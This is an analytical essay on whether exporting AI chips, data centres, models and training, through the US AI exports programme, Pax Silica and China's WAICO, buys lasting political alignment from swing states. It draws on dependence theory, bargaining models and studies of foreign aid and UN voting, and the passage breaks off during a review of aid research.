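# Does Access to a Country's AI Stack Buy Lasting Political Alignment?

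## What is being offered, and what would count as lasting alignment?

States have long supplied other states with money, weapons and know-how, partly in the hope of political support in return. Since 2025 the United States and China have made similar offers with artificial intelligence (AI). They offer some or all of the *AI stack*, the layers a country needs to run AI: chips, data centres and cloud services, models, applications, and the skills and standards that go with them. The *supplier* is the state whose government or firms provide these things, and the *recipient* is the state that gets them. The recipients of most interest are *swing states*, countries that have committed to neither Washington nor Beijing and whose choices both try to influence.

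Officials on both sides describe the offers in political as well as commercial terms, but they seldom say what a recipient would have to do for an offer to succeed. A country can fill its data centres with American chips and still vote against the United States at the United Nations. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the United States meant the offer to achieve.

### The layers of the stack

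AI chips, which are processors that perform very large numbers of calculations in parallel, form the bottom layer. Nvidia and AMD design the best-known ones. Operators install them by the thousand in data centres, and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computing power over the internet as cloud services. Models run on this hardware. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* gives OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as examples. Applications use models for particular tasks in places such as clinics, banks or farm advisory services. The last layer consists of the engineers a country trains on one supplier's tools and the technical and legal rules it writes with that supplier's products in mind.

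A recipient can take different layers from different countries. It can run a Chinese model on American chips, or an American application in a data centre with Chinese network equipment. This is one reason the US government decided to sell the layers together.

### What the United States offers

American policy began by rationing AI chips, roughly according to how politically close a country was to Washington. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or "diffusion rule". It sorted countries into three tiers, which the law firm Finnegan summarises as few restrictions for allies, moderate ones for a middle group and significant ones for the rest. Countries that weren't allies faced a cap of 50,000 graphics processing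 units (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip) each, not counting sales to specially vetted buyers. A friendly government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced compute resources* gave exporters 120 days to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued, among other objections, that the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Biden and Trump administrations therefore both believed that access to chips affects how other governments feel about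 the United States, but they drew opposite conclusions from that belief.

Formal repeal did not come until 19 November 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same regulation added a narrower control, which requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file certain reports.

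Between the withdrawal and the repeal, the US government had shifted its emphasis to selling. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program, in which consortia of companies propose packages covering the whole stack. Each consortium has to name target countries and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. In return the government offers diplomatic help and priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

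The order creates no new money or lending powers. It relies on powers Congress had already given to bodies such as the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, and it leaves export-control law in force. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calculated in *Promoting the Stack* that the Export-Import Bank had about $100 billion of unused lending capacity and the Development Finance Corporation $11 billion, for all purposes.

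According to IAPS, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the packages should be complete because foreign governments, particularly in poorer countries, struggle to make sense of the many separate products American firms sell. Chinese companies, he said, sell turnkey packages that are easy to understand.

The programme has moved slowly. The Commerce Department launched it in October 2025 with a request for comments in the Federal Register (2025). The department announced a call for proposals in March 2026 and accepted them from April to the end of June. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reports that it received 78. On 16 November 2026 the department designated the first 33 consortia. By then the programme had been renamed the American SI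 Exports Program, because a later executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a "menu" of packages that American diplomats will offer to foreign buyers. A second phase, open to applications since 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

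Under the terms in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), designated consortia receive priority attention from officials but are not guaranteed an export licence, financing or a customer. Applicants did not have to name a buyer. By late November 2026 the programme had therefore produced a list of sellers, and Stan's account of the designations includes no foreign purchase.

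Washington has authorised chips in bulk through a different channel, agreements with individual governments. A recent agreement, dated 23 November 2026, allows Qatar up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The conditions in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) cover physical and remote access to the chips and checks on who the customers are, and BIS will monitor compliance. None of the announced conditions concerns Qatar's foreign policy.

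The stated purpose of the exports in Order 14320 is to "strengthen relationships with our allies and secure our continued technological dominance". The order's policy clause adds a second aim, to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership depends on "our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". These aims concern keeping existing allies and limiting rivals' reach. Officials do not promise in these statements that the exports will turn other countries into allies, although the hope that they will is what makes swing states interesting.

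### Pax Silica, WAICO and the Chinese offer

Each power has also founded a club of countries. The United States launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. It aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to models, among countries that trust one another. Its declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, holds out access to the "full stack" for "trusted partners". The declaration is not binding, and Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, found few tangible outcomes after the second summit in June 2026.

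On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement creating the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The agreement's stated purpose, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), is international cooperation and global governance of AI "for the benefit of all humanity". Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization a year earlier in sharper terms, warning delegates from developing countries of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

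China's offer leans towards the upper layers of the stack. Outlook Business lists training, research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models, which a recipient can download and run on its own machines. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, China added 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University.

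Joining a coalition does not guarantee a country access to chips. Singapore was among the first signatories of the Pax Silica declaration, but eleven months later BIS introduced new licences for five countries, including Singapore.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A supplier that offers AI access might get any of four things in return, and public debate tends to run them together.

The least demanding outcome is a purchase. A ministry or company pays for chips, cloud services or models because they suit its needs, and it may well buy from the rival too. The American exports programme aims most directly at this outcome. Its call for proposals favours markets where US backing could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

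A recipient goes further if it excludes the rival's product, either by no longer buying it or by banning it. The American rules go only partway toward this. They keep firms from countries of concern out of the package, including as subcontractors and local partners, and they rule out Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters the developer publishes). But these rules apply to the sellers, and nothing in the call for proposals stops a country that buys an American package from also running a Chinese one.

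*Compliance* means that the recipient does one specific thing the supplier asked for. Qatar complies if it keeps to the access controls and customer checks in its chip deal. Malaysia would comply if it clamped down on smuggling in response to the November 2026 regulation, in which BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter licensing. Exclusion and compliance can coincide. A government that removes Huawei equipment because Washington made this a condition has done both, but one that removes it on the advice of its own security service has only excluded a rival.

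*Alignment* is the most demanding of the four. It means the recipient's foreign policy moves towards the supplier's positions on matters outside the deal, such as sanctions on Russia, the status of Taiwan or a vote on the Middle East. No chip contract covers these matters, so the supplier cannot enforce agreement on them as it can enforce an audit of a data centre.

The four are not successive stages, and a purchase does not necessarily bring alignment nearer. A recipient may comply in order to avoid aligning. It accepts the inspections, takes the chips and keeps its ties with the other side, a strategy that international relations scholars call *hedging*. A country may also align without buying anything, because it already shares the supplier's view of the world. Sales figures and signed security terms are good evidence of purchases and compliance, but poor evidence of anything else.

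### What "lasting" would mean

Alignment that appears in the month of a signing ceremony may be only courtesy. It should be called lasting only if it survives the events most likely to end it.

One such event is the end of the supplier's benefits, which with AI may include a subsidised loan, a generous chip quota or free training. If the recipient then drifts back to its old positions, its support depended on the supplier continuing to provide those benefits.

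Another test is whether support survives a change of government in the recipient country. Leaders often sign these deals with much personal publicity, and their successors may have campaigned against them. If support ends when a president leaves office, it was personal to that president. This test is less useful in a monarchy such as Qatar, where the same family stays in power, so a long record of good relations there is weaker evidence of what chips would do in a country with contested elections.

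The hardest test of alignment is whether it lasts when a rival makes a better offer. A recipient may look loyal only because it has no good *outside option* (the best alternative it could get from another supplier or build itself). Observers can tell attachment from a lack of choice only when a comparable or cheaper alternative becomes available.

These tests do not set a fixed number of years, because a decade of alignment without an election or a rival bid would prove little. The supplier's policy can also change. A new administration in Washington withdrew the diffusion rule four months after the old one had issued it, and a recipient that had planned around its quotas would have had to start again. The American exports programme is newer and has not yet been through a change of government in the United States, let alone the full set of tests abroad, so most evidence on duration has to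 come from the supply of aid, arms and earlier technologies.

### How researchers measure alignment

The most common measure of political alignment is voting in the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has a vote on dozens of resolutions each year. *Voting coincidence* is the share of those resolutions on which two countries vote the same way. The result depends heavily on how one treats abstentions.

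Suppose the United States votes yes or no on each of ten resolutions, and a recipient sides with it on four, opposes it on three and abstains on three. If only identical votes count, the recipient's score is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. If an abstention counts as half an agreement, the score is (4 + 1.5) ÷ 10 = 0.55. The recipient then signs a chip deal and, when the same resolutions return the next year, abstains on two that it had opposed. The first score stays at 0.40, and the second rises to (4 + 2.5) ÷ 10 = 0.65. A third convention leaves out abstentions and divides agreements by agreements plus oppositions, under which the same change raises the score from 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.57 to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80.

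| | Same vote | Opposite vote | Abstains | Only identical votes count | Abstention counts half | Abstentions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| After | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Two analysts could both do the arithmetic correctly, yet one could report that the deal had no effect and the other that it had a large one. This could plausibly happen because abstaining is an easy way for a government to please one power without openly joining it.

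Voting coincidence is also a weak measure because it can change when the recipient's positions have not. If next year's agenda includes more resolutions on which the United States stands nearly alone, almost every country's score falls. The supplier may also change its position. In February 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on the war in Ukraine after supporting similar ones in 2022 and 2023, so countries that kept supporting such resolutions no longer voted with it.

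Estimated policy positions, or *ideal points*, deal with part of this. The method assumes that every country has a position on a line and that every resolution has two cut-offs on the same line, one between "no" and "abstain" and one between "abstain" and "yes". A statistical model estimates the positions and cut-offs that best account for all the recorded votes together, so the analyst no longer has to decide how to score an abstention. To make years comparable, the model uses resolutions that return in nearly identical wording. A country that begins to vote differently on these has probably changed its position. The main limitation is that a single line represents all of foreign policy, so a country that moves towards Washington on Ukraine and away from it on Gaza may seem not to have moved. It also matters whether a study reports the recipient's own position or its distance from the supplier,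 because the distance also changes when the supplier moves.

Most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government gives up little by voting as another country wants. *Event data* are meant to capture what states do outside the chamber. Researchers, now mostly using software, search news reports for events such as visits, threats, aid shipments and expulsions of diplomats, and record who did what to whom. Each type of event has a score for how cooperative or hostile it is, and researchers add up the scores to measure a relationship by month or year. These data reflect changes quickly, but they depend on what newspapers cover. A chip deal itself generates a burst of friendly headlines, which a careless analyst could mistake for the deal's political effect.

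Finally, there are single high-stakes choices, such as whether to host a foreign military base, recognise Beijing or Taipei, or join a round of sanctions. These come closest to what a supplier would want from a swing state, and they are difficult to fake. They are also rare, and each has its own local history, so it is hard to say what the recipient would have done without the supply. Signing up to Pax Silica or WAICO looks similar but is weaker evidence of alignment, which concerns what a country does beyond the deal. Both come with promises of technology or training, so the signature is part of the deal itself.

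### The selection problem

Even with better measurement, the main obstacle would be establishing whether access to chips causes alignment. Suppose a study finds that countries with more American chips vote with the United States more often. The chips may have caused the votes, through gratitude, dependence or fear of losing supply. Or the causation may run the other way, because suppliers choose their recipients and prefer friends. The diffusion rule gave allies the easiest access and let friendly governments double their quotas, so chip exports under it would have been correlated with support for the United States in United Nations votes even if no chip had changed a vote. Or a shared threat may explain both. A government that fears China has its own reasons to side with Washington and to buy from it, and Washington has reasons to supply that government. In that case, the votes would be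 much the same without the chips.

Countries that gain access to a supplier's AI stack may already have been moving towards that supplier politically. This *selection problem* also affects research on aid, arms and technology transfer. Following one country over time only partly solves it, since a newly elected government may turn towards the United States and sign a chip deal in the same year. The more convincing studies look for cases where supply rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the recipient's politics, then check whether its foreign policy changed in response.

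## How could access to technology change a recipient's foreign policy?

A researcher who finds a case where supply changed for outside reasons still has to know what response to look for. The recipient's votes might change at once, over a decade, or only when the supplier threatens to cut off access, depending on why access matters to the recipient's government.

Access to technology could plausibly change a recipient's foreign policy in four ways. In an *exchange*, the recipient gives political support in return for access. Under *dependence*, it yields to the supplier's wishes because losing access would hurt it. Through *domestic constituencies*, the firms, officials and engineers who gain from the tie press their government to protect it. Through *goodwill*, the public comes to like the supplier, which makes siding with that country popular. One chip deal may work in several of these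 ways at once, but the support would last for a different length of time under each.

### Exchange: support as payment

Suppose a government gets a discount on chips and in return votes with the supplier on a disputed resolution. Once the discount ends, the government loses that reason to vote with the supplier, so exchange secures support only while the supplier keeps providing benefits. The supplier may also have to offer more for later votes, since a government that has traded one vote knows it can ask for something in return for the next.

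An exchange of votes for technology is hard to time because a vote is over in a minute, while a large data centre takes years to build and then stays in the country. Once the data centre is running, the recipient has little reason to keep voting with the supplier unless the supplier still controls something the data centre needs, such as replacement chips or software. The recipient would then be voting that way because it depends on the supplier, not in exchange for the data centre.

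### Dependence: the power to interrupt

The classic account of dependence is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), much of which concerns Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the east and south-east. Both sides gained from this trade, but the smaller countries would have lost more if it had ended. Germany bought a large share of a small country's exports, while that country supplied only a small share of Germany's imports. Germany could find other suppliers, but its partner could not quickly find other buyers. Hirschman argued that influence comes from the power to interrupt a relationship that the partner values and cannot easily replace. The stronger country need not use this power, because its partner can foresee what would happen.

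Germany also paid above world prices for East European exports. Hirschman denied that it needed these subsidies to gain influence, as Wagner (1988) points out in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, though some readers have concluded that they were the source of that influence. Hirschman thought even "harmless" trade between a big country and a small one carried the same potential, whether or not anyone had planned it. If he was right, ordinary commercial sales of chips could give Washington influence it never sought.

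Wagner rejects this conclusion. Two governments that trade with each other already bargain over how to divide the gains, and the one that needs the trade less can get better economic terms. If it also wants a political concession, it has to give up some of those terms. It will do so only if it values the concession more than the money, and the other government will agree only if it values the money more than the concession. An unequal relationship does not determine whether such a swap exists. A large state that already sets its tariffs to extract as much as it can has nothing left to trade for political influence.

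This objection has some force for AI, because private companies set the price of chips and keep the profit. If a country pays nearly as much for chips as they are worth to it, it would lose little if Washington cut off the supply. But Wagner allows that a supplier's bargaining power may exceed its market power when users face a sudden interruption, as with oil. The same may be true of AI services. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that the possibility of withdrawal is enough to shift bargaining power towards the supplier, particularly once an institution has built its workflows around one family of models.

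Recent statistical work supports part of Hirschman's argument. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) measured how much harm countries could do one another by disrupting trade, and compared this with their diplomatic records. When one country's power over another grew, the two engaged and negotiated more. This suggests that governments take the threat seriously, but it doesn't show that they make concessions. Liu and Yang also found that countries build up such power when relations worsen, in anticipation of disputes. The selection problem can therefore work in the opposite direction. If a supplier deepens dependence mainly where it expects trouble, dependence will coincide with bad relations even if it does produce concessions.

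Total trade is a poor guide to who holds this power. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) models what happens after a sanction, when buyers look for new sellers and sellers for new buyers. The damage depends on how well they succeed and on whether production can continue without the missing input. By this measure, a handful of economies are far more powerful than nearly all others, and a country's trade balance reveals little about how powerful it is.

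### Control of a network's hub

Hirschman mainly considered pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) extended the argument to networks such as international payments and the internet. These networks tend to form around a few *hubs* that carry most of the traffic. New users join the service that others already use, and large operators have lower costs and learn faster, so an early lead tends to grow. Companies build the hubs for profit, but a government with legal authority over them can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut users off (the "chokepoint effect").

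A government also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States, acting with its allies, could monitor and exclude countries from SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers. It also collected vast amounts of information from American internet companies, but it had no suitable institution for making them shut other countries out. The European Union had legal authority over SWIFT but could make little use of that authority because its financial regulation was split among its members.

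For AI, the United States has such an institution in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports. The customer checks in Qatar's chip deal may also give American officials some view of who uses the computing power. But hub power has limits. Farrell and Newman say the oil market has too many sellers for any one point of control, and AI models could come to resemble oil in this way even if advanced chips do not.

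Dependence should last as long as leaving the supplier is difficult, which could be much longer than any payment lasts. The recipient doesn't have to like the supplier, and the dependence may continue even as resentment grows.

### A simple bargaining condition

Hirschman's argument and Wagner's objection both turn on what a recipient would lose by refusing. A simple condition puts the parts together. The recipient concedes if

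cost of the concession < (value of access − outside option) × (chance of losing access after refusing − chance of losing it even after complying)

The value of access is net of its price, and the outside option is what the recipient would get elsewhere, net of switching costs. The first bracket is therefore what the recipient would lose in a cut-off. The second is how much obedience changes the risk of a cut-off.

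In an example with invented numbers, access is worth 100 to the recipient and its best alternative is worth 70. If the recipient refuses the supplier's demand, it has a 0.6 chance of losing access, so it can expect 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 = 82. If it complies, the chance is 0.1 and it can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97, minus its loss from the concession. It will therefore accept a loss of at most 15, the difference between 97 and 82. The supplier can get a concession with a loss of 10, such as an inspection regime, but not one with a loss of 20, such as a break with an important trading partner.

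The table varies one part of the example at a time, except in the last row, where both chances change. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Value of access | Outside option | Chance of loss after refusing | Chance of loss after complying | Most the recipient will concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 70 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 15 |
| A rival improves its offer | 100 | 90 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 |
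| Leaving becomes more expensive | 100 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 25 |
| The supplier raises its price by 20 | 80 | 70 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 |
| The supplier is reluctant to cut anyone off | 100 | 70 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 |
| The supplier cuts off compliant and defiant countries alike | 100 | 70 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Harsher threats also alarm compliant countries | 100 | 70 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 12 |

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses a stricter version in which refusal always means losing access and compliance always preserves it. The recipient then concedes up to its full loss from being cut off, which is 30 in the starting case. In the paper's model, a dominant country can raise its power by improving its own offer or worsening its partners' alternatives. A demand that partners use less of a home-made substitute worsens their alternatives, even if it looks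 like an ordinary commercial term.

They also find that a supplier's power rises disproportionately as it approaches full control of an input. Going from 85 to 95 per cent of supply matters a great deal, because that 10 per cent can be enough to meet a medium-sized country's needs. A small second source may therefore protect a recipient better than its market share suggests.

The last two rows of the table concern the supplier's promise of restraint towards countries that comply, which discussions of leverage often leave out. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that coercion needs this promise to be credible, as well as the threat against those who refuse. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* (Pauly, 2025) describes a dilemma in which steps that make the threat more believable tend to make the promise less so. In the last row, harsher threats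 raise the chance of a cut-off after refusing from 0.6 to 0.8, but they also make compliant countries less sure they will be spared, and the supplier can extract only 12 instead of 15.

An episode in June 2026 shows how a supplier country can make its assurances less credible without trying to coerce anyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The reported motive was cybersecurity. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, including customers in allied countries. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. The allied countries had not refused any demand, so other governments had good reason to raise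 their estimate of the risk of losing access even if they complied with US demands.

### Supporters inside the recipient country

The bargaining condition treats the recipient as one decision-maker with one set of costs and benefits. Frieden (2026), in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, thinks much analysis goes wrong by making this assumption. A government's foreign policy already reflects pressure from groups at home, and outside help may just give it more to hand out to those groups without changing that policy. To change the policy, the help has to change what powerful groups want or how much power they have. For example, if the army is blocking a concession, aid to the government may achieve nothing, but military aid that depends on the army accepting the concession might work.

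Frieden describes how joining a supplier's network can build domestic support for staying in it. As the network grows, more groups in the recipient country want to join. Once the government does join, those groups become richer and more influential, which makes leaving harder. With AI, they might include local data-centre operators, companies that sell applications built on an American or Chinese model, and engineers whose skills are worth most on one supplier's tools. These groups remain when the government changes, so their support may outlast the government that signed the deal. But when members leave a network, it becomes less valuable to its remaining supporters, and more members leave as a result.

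These groups want access and will probably lobby for whatever keeps it. They may help the supplier on smuggling controls or on keeping a rival's equipment out, but a data-centre operator has no obvious interest in how its government votes on the Middle East unless the supplier has tied chips to that vote. Domestic constituencies should therefore sustain purchases and compliance more reliably than alignment. A supplier can also make requests of the firms directly, and Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger note in separate work that these may be a small burden for a firm and worth much more to the supplier. A firm can agree to stop dealing with a rival, for example, but only its government can recognise Taipei or join a sanctions vote.

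Goodwill works through the wider population. If people credit a foreign country with a better clinic or a free training course, their government loses less support by siding with that country and may even gain votes. Goodwill usually forms slowly and could survive the end of a contract or a change of government, which would make it the most durable of the four routes. It is also the hardest for a supplier to direct, because people who like American technology may still oppose American policy on a war or a tariff. Much of the stack is also invisible to the public. A farmer who uses an advice app has little reason to know who designed the chips behind it, so training places and branded applications seem better suited to earning goodwill than data centres.

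### Forces that work against the supplier

*Reverse leverage is* a recipient's ability to extract concessions from a supplier that also needs the relationship. If American companies have invested billions in a recipient's data centres, or Washington wants above all to keep Chinese equipment out, cutting the country off would hurt the United States as well. The recipient knows this and expects the supplier to tolerate a refusal. In the invented example, when the chance of a cut-off after refusing falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the most the recipient will concede falls from 15 to 3. The recipient may also demand better terms for staying. Political scientists have tested for this pattern with data on American military aid.

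Domestic politics in the supplier country makes reverse leverage more likely. Frieden observes that a threat is credible only if the government making it can withstand pressure from people at home who would be hurt by carrying it out. The goods that matter most to the recipient may also be the most profitable for the supplier's exporters, who would then lobby hardest against a cut-off.

Hirschman came to doubt his own early argument. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he argued that a small country that depends on a large one thinks constantly about its dependence and works to escape it, while the large country has more important business and may not notice until the tie has already loosened.

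The second force is competition from other suppliers, which improves the recipient's outside option. Wagner expected lopsided dependence to matter even less once third countries are involved. Another serious AI supplier emerged in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that others can download and run themselves. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the result as an additional credible supplier at an existing price. It also finds that many users still pay several times more for closed models, which suggests that switching is expensive, though how expensive depends on the layer of the stack. Even so, a recipient may be able to benefit without switching, by using the rival's offer to seek better terms from its current supplier. If that supplier offers a discount, it gives up revenue to keep loyalty it used to get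 for free.

Hedging makes a country's threat to switch to a rival supplier more believable, because a country that already runs some of the rival's equipment can expand it faster than one starting from scratch. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) makes the general point that no one holds a chokepoint over a country that can obtain a critical input through several channels. Maintaining several channels means duplication and lost efficiency, which may be too much for a poor country with one small data centre.

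Finally, recipients can invest in becoming independent of the supplier. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. China and Europe responded by building their own satellite systems, BeiDou and Galileo, and Russia restored its ageing GLONASS. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute these systems to the mere possibility of denial, which was enough to motivate even close allies. According to Farrell and Newman, an American decision to exclude ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from global supply chains similarly appears to have led Beijing to rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

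A country that uses its leverage can therefore lose it sooner. In Clayton and colleagues' model, governments that expect pressure subsidise home alternatives and restrict foreign ones, which leaves them all poorer than they would have been without the pressure. The dominant country can keep more power overall by binding itself to limit its coercion, for example through an international organisation, because others then have less reason to leave. For AI, such a promise would have to outlast the administration that made it, which the diffusion rule did not. Most swing states also cannot build advanced chips, so their threat to become self-reliant is weaker than Europe's or China's was.

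### Observations that would tell the routes apart

The routes differ most clearly when the supplier's benefits end, the government changes or a rival makes a better offer, which are the three tests of lasting alignment.

| Route | The supplier ends its subsidies | A new government takes office | A rival makes a better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Support ends | Support continues if the new government wants the same payment | The rival can buy the support |
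| Dependence | Support continues while leaving is costly | Support continues for the same reason | Support weakens once the offer covers the cost of switching |
| Domestic constituencies | Support lasts while the groups still profit | Support survives if the groups keep their influence | The groups resist the change |
| Goodwill | Support fades slowly | Support survives if the new government heeds public opinion | Little changes |

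In practice these events often coincide, so the timing and subject of a recipient's concessions also matter. If a recipient is exchanging votes for access, its support should rise before a decision on a loan or a chip quota and fall after the last delivery. Concessions that arise from dependence should appear when the supplier threatens to restrict access, even if it offers nothing new, and should be larger in countries that would find it harder to leave the supplier.

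The release of Kimi K3 offers a useful test of dependence on American models, because it made a rival model available to every country at once and had nothing to do with politics in any one recipient country. If fear of losing American models was sustaining support for Washington, that support should have weakened more in countries with enough computing power to run Kimi K3 than in countries without it. This test would be less useful for measuring dependence on chips, since a downloadable model still needs hardware.

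To test whether access creates domestic constituencies for the tie with the supplier, researchers could look at who defends it in budget hearings and the press after an election, and whether those people earn money from it. They could also compare countries where the supplier trained local engineers and hired local firms with countries where it ran a closed facility. If access creates goodwill, it should appear in opinion surveys before it affects policy, and more strongly among people who know where the technology came from. Its effect on policy should be greatest where governments face real elections.

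A chip shortage would help separate the effect of access from existing differences between countries that seek the chips and those that don't, because some willing buyers would go without. If the foreign policies of those buyers moved towards the supplier's as much as the policies of countries that received chips, access itself probably made little difference.

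## Has foreign aid changed how recipients vote at the United Nations?

Foreign aid provides a long record for testing these routes. The United States has given aid to most developing countries for decades, and those countries vote in the General Assembly every year. Since the 1980s, the US government has openly asked for votes in return. Researchers disagree about how much support the aid bought.

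### A law that linked aid to votes

By the early 1980s the United States was losing most General Assembly votes, often to countries it was helping to fund. In 1983 Jeane Kirkpatrick, its ambassador to the United Nations, told a Senate subcommittee that how countries voted should be one of the criteria for giving them aid. Heraty and Kilby, in *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, trace the legal link between aid and voting to the same year, when Congress required the State Department to identify the votes that mattered most to the United States and told USAID, the American aid agency, to consider how countries had voted on them. Congress also authorised the president to withhold aid from habitual opponents. In 1986 the Reagan administration publicly promised to use this power.

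Kegley and Hook (1991), in *U.S. Foreign Aid and U.N. Voting*, checked whether the policy worked. Average voting coincidence with the United States across all UN members fell from 23.7 per cent in 1986 to 18.7 per cent in 1987 and 15.4 per cent in 1988. Among the 31 largest recipients of American aid, it fell in 29 countries in the first year after the announcement and in all of them except Israel in the second.

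Within this group, countries that received more aid voted with the United States more often (a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.6). But a country's votes in one year predicted its votes in the next almost perfectly. Once Kegley and Hook allowed for this, they found no detectable effect of aid on later votes or of votes on later aid.

The second result helps explain the first. The administration hardly carried out its threat. Total aid fell by about a quarter between 1985 and 1989 as budgets tightened, and five countries that mattered to American security received more than half of what remained. If anything, countries that had moved towards the United States in 1985 lost aid two years later, though this was the only clear result among sixteen such comparisons. Under the bargaining condition, recipients had little reason to obey, because obeying barely changed their risk of losing aid.

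Kegley and Hook studied only five years, during which the United States barely acted on the threat it had written into law. They also counted every vote, including many that American officials did not care about. Their results are good evidence that writing a threat into law is not enough to change votes, but they do little to show that aid cannot change them.

### Votes that mattered to Washington

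*U.S. Foreign Aid and UN Voting* (Wang, 1999) covered 65 developing countries and only the votes that the State Department had listed as important. The State Department listed 116 such votes between 1984 and 1993, or about 12 a year. Nearly half concerned Middle East peace or foreign interventions such as the Soviet presence in Afghanistan.

Wang measured the American share of all the aid a country received, and separated the size of that share from its latest yearly change. Only the change had a detectable effect on votes. When the American share rose by ten percentage points, the rate at which the country voted with the United States rose the next year by 2.1 points if only identical votes count, or by 3.1 points on the State Department's measure, which leaves out abstentions. With 12 important votes a year, a 2.1-point rise is about one extra vote every four years.

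These estimates also imply that the effect fades quickly. In Wang's equation, 28 per cent of a change in coincidence carries over into the next year. A single increase in aid therefore leaves coincidence 2.1 points higher in the first year, 0.6 points higher in the second and less than 0.2 points higher in the third, even if the United States keeps paying at the new level. To get steady support, it would have to keep raising its share. This looks more like an exchange of votes for new money than like dependence. Dependence should have made the countries that relied most on American aid the most obliging.

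Wang measured aid before votes, which rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation but not the selection problem. A change of government could bring both more aid and friendlier votes. The American share of a country's aid can also rise simply because another donor leaves.

### Aid that governments can spend as they like

In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006) addressed selection more directly and also asked whether some kinds of aid buy more votes than others. Project aid pays for something specific, such as a school or a power line. Programme aid, which includes general budget support (money for the treasury), food aid and debt relief, leaves the government more choice. Aid can also be a grant or a loan, and it may be *tied*, meaning the recipient has to spend it on the donor's goods and services. If governments trade votes for aid, they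 should give more votes for money they can use freely.

The study covers 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. It counts a match when a country and the United States voted the same way or both abstained, which happened in 22 per cent of votes on average. The statistical model controls for permanent differences between countries, changes that affected all countries in a given year, and how democratic and powerful each country was.

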